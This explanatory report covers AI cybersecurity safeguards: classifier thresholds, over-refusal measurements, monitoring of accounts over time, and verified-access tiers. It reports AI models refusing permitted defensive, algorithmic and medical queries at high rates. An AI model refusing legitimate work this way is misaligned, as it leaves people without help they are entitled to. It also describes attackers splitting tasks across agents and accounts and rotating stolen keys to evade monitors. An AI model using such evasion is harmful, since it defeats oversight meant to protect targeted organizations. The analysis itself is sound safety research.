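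The engineer's request for an exploit therefore belongs in the high-risk category, and Anthropic intends to block it. The classifier is correct under Anthropic's policy, but the block is a false alarm if judged by what the engineer will do with the exploit. Published false positive rates can differ simply because they use different definitions of a false positive.

Some boundaries also require the classifier to assess the program before it can categorize the request. Debugging is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. If a user asks why a file-encrypting program crashes, the correct category depends on whether the program is ransomware.

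Other boundaries move over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so a request can become less sensitive when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also depends on what existing tools can find. Its example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, but today it would rate zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

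### The safety margin as a choice of threshold

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

Choosing the margin means choosing a threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can tell about it. Let M be the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

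p × M > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as:

p > B ÷ (B + M)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is a 1% chance of harm. Requests with a 2% chance of being harmful are then blocked, even though about 98% of them are harmless. If a missed attack is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

This helps explain why Fable 5 has a wider margin than earlier models. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, which raises M. If a weaker model answers the blocked request, the user loses less, which lowers B. Both changes lower the threshold.

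Each step costs more than the one before, as in this invented example with a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 200 | |
| 1% | 95 | 700 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 2,200 | 375 |

Lowering the blocking threshold from 1% to 0.1% blocks four more harmful requests and 1,500 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, but not if it is 99 times as bad. A developer can measure the numbers of blocks, at least roughly, but how much worse a missed attack is remains a judgement, and its customers may disagree about it.

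The margin also protects against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier may unlock a request in the margin, which was probably harmless, without unlocking the requests that matter most. Anthropic says the method Amazon's researchers found was this kind of jailbreak. Every model Anthropic tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration, and Anthropic describes the unlocked work as routine defence.

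Anthropic still trained a classifier to block that method after the US government responded to Amazon's findings by placing export controls on the model. By Anthropic's own account, the added protection covered work that was unlikely to be dangerous and caused more false alarms. A margin can also be narrowed later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that an update to the separate biology classifier made it block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

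### How often the safeguards block harmless work

Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model. This figure includes justified blocks. It is also an average over all users, so the rate for people who work in security could be much higher. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 sessions concern security, and the classifier interrupts half of them and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would then be about 2%, well under 5%.

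Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would stop some harmless requests at first and that the company was working on improvements. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes bug reports from users. Mike Famulare, a disease modeler, reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Such reports prove that gross errors occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

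Anthropic warns in its help page *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that classifiers on its generally available models may also interrupt defensive work, including malware analysis and exploit validation. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware as benign for Fable 5, so at least some of these interruptions would be errors by its own categories.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent measurement of refusals on real defensive requests, but it tested older models, all three from 2024. It used 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Vague or evasive answers counted as refusals, along with outright ones. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

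| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system more secure | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. A classifier that used embeddings of the prompts predicted refusals fairly well (ROC AUC 0.827), while one that used only the presence of attack terms and claims of authorization did little better than guessing (0.572), so the models were not simply matching keywords. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones. Defenders can hardly avoid such requests, because they have to discuss the attacks they are trying to stop.

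Prompts that said the work was authorized were refused more often (21.8%) than the rest (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, or may treat them as a sign that the request is sensitive. Users may also mention authorization mainly when a request is sensitive, which would produce the same difference.

To separate these explanations, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused prompts, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This drop is weak evidence if they retried only the refused prompts, as their wording suggests, because the rate could then only have fallen. The 50% refusal rate they report for prompts with both attack terms and a claim of authorization is also weak evidence, because the other published rates imply that only about ten prompts had both.

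Evidence on current monitors comes from tests designed for other purposes. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) asked models to find patterns in strings of zeros and ones. The strings contained no code or instructions, yet Fable 5's cybersecurity filter refused 16% of the queries. Claude Opus 5 refused all 27 queries in a pilot, while the older Opus 4.8 refused none. These refusals were clear errors, but the queries were too unusual for the rates to apply to ordinary programming or defensive work.

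The refusals also distorted the measurement of ability. Fable 5's final accuracy was 0.89 when refusals counted as failures and 0.99 on the queries it answered. A benchmark of offensive code generation has the same problem, because a low score may reflect the model's safeguards more than its skill.

A medical study suggests that the harm from a false alarm depends on how the user reaches the model. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions on one rare-disease benchmark. None of the study's 1,945 refusals showed any sign that Opus 4.8 had answered instead. A user in that position gets no answer, so a false alarm does more harm than it would with a fallback model.

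None of these tests measures a current monitor's false positive rate on a representative sample of security work. To measure it, experts would have to label real requests both by Anthropic's categories and by whether the user was actually authorized, which outsiders usually cannot check.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

A monitor can also lack context because it receives only part of the work. Ransomware does harm by combining functions that list, encrypt and delete files, so a monitor that classified each function correctly on its own would still miss that harm.

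OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore assesses risk for whole operations and campaigns. The disasters in its threat model include a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about fifty organizations. The group had separate streams of work for break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, malware development and finding flaws in security products. A lead AI agent split some tasks among many other agents, and saved records let a new session continue where the last one had stopped. Someone who saw only the study of a security product might have taken it for ordinary vulnerability research.

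The case shows that attackers divide work this way, but not that the division got their requests past the safeguards. Much of the work, such as developing malware, was obviously harmful. The group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards.

The usual response is to review an account's activity over time. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone building ransomware, and each of the three functions is ten times as common among their requests as among other people's. One such request raises the probability that the account belongs to someone building ransomware to about 0.1%. If the three requests are independent evidence, all three raise it to about 9%, which could justify a closer look.

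But the requests are not independent, because the developer of a backup tool also needs all three functions. Finding them in one account therefore adds less evidence than the calculation implies. Joining the pieces reconstructs the whole program but leaves open the question of whether it is ransomware or a backup tool. Other activity in the account, such as a draft of a payment demand, may help to answer that question.

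OpenAI escalates accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale can count towards a threshold. OpenAI can then add monitoring, apply stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier for each of their users, so that one user's misuse need not affect the others.

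OpenAI calls this enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. The enforcement also depends on linking activity to one user. Someone who splits work across several accounts or several companies' models leaves only part of the record with each. Linder and colleagues, whose ratings apply to single requests, expect that examining sequences of requests would detect more of this divided work, but not all of it.

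### Verified access

A verified-access programme checks who users are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. Anyone can claim authorization in a prompt, but a programme can require evidence that is harder to fake.

OpenAI measured how many defensive tasks its models completed with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, an access level in its programme for defenders.

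| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Both models reached 100% on finding, analysing and repairing vulnerabilities with Daybreak Blue access. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests even with this access, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the remaining restrictions work.

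The rise from 2.4% to 92% comes from a change in permission, so the lower figure is almost useless as a measure of Astra's ability to write exploits. The rise also indicates how much defensive work the standard safeguards prevent, at least for this kind of task. However, OpenAI chose the tasks, so the figures do not measure the share of real defensive requests that fail. They also do not show how well the programme distinguishes defenders from attackers, since an attacker with approved access could presumably complete the same tasks.

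Anthropic had a single level of verified access until October 2026. According to its updated *Cyber Verification Program*, there are now three, which cover Claude Mythos models from version 5.1 onward and Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5 onward.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default for organizations |
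| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 |

No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. A model can help an approved tester develop an exploit but must still refuse requests for ransomware meant for extortion.

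Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access has to prove their identity and describe their work. A company's own red team also has to document the company's security programme, name its leader, show certificates or published work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is much better evidence of authorization than a sentence in a prompt. But a general promise doesn't establish who owns the server in a particular request, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks.

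### Stolen accounts and other limits of verification

Verification establishes who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. Anthropic's threat report describes several attackers who used API keys stolen from its customers. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist rotated stolen keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Stolen keys make review across sessions harder because the attacker's activity is mixed with an honest customer's.

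Both companies respond with stricter account security. OpenAI gives individual members Daybreak Blue only if they turn on its advanced account protection. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and, for Defense Access, currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting API keys for that tier. A seven-day limit would have cut short the three weeks of misuse, but in one of the affiliates' break-ins, bulk data theft came only hours after first access. Malware that stays on a victim's computer can also keep stealing new login sessions as old ones expire.

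A genuine identity doesn't guarantee honest use either. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters for Defense Access. In a case like this, a record of real payments would be good evidence of skill but would mislead Anthropic about the applicant's purpose. Anthropic normally requires programme members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse after approval, though some organizations are exempt.

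Strict verification also excludes some legitimate defenders. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, however experienced they are. According to the earlier October version of Anthropic's page, an organization may fail to qualify because of its legal environment, or because someone might divert its access or force the organization to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria concern the risk that someone else will gain the capability, so an applicant can fail them without having done anything wrong.

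Campbell and colleagues argue that restrictions burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose models without safeguards. Anthropic's cases suggest that these models cannot always fully replace those with safeguards. The criminal with the penetration-testing platform tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. Attackers' theft of access to ordinary models is weaker evidence, because it also gives them free computing and lets them act under someone else's name.
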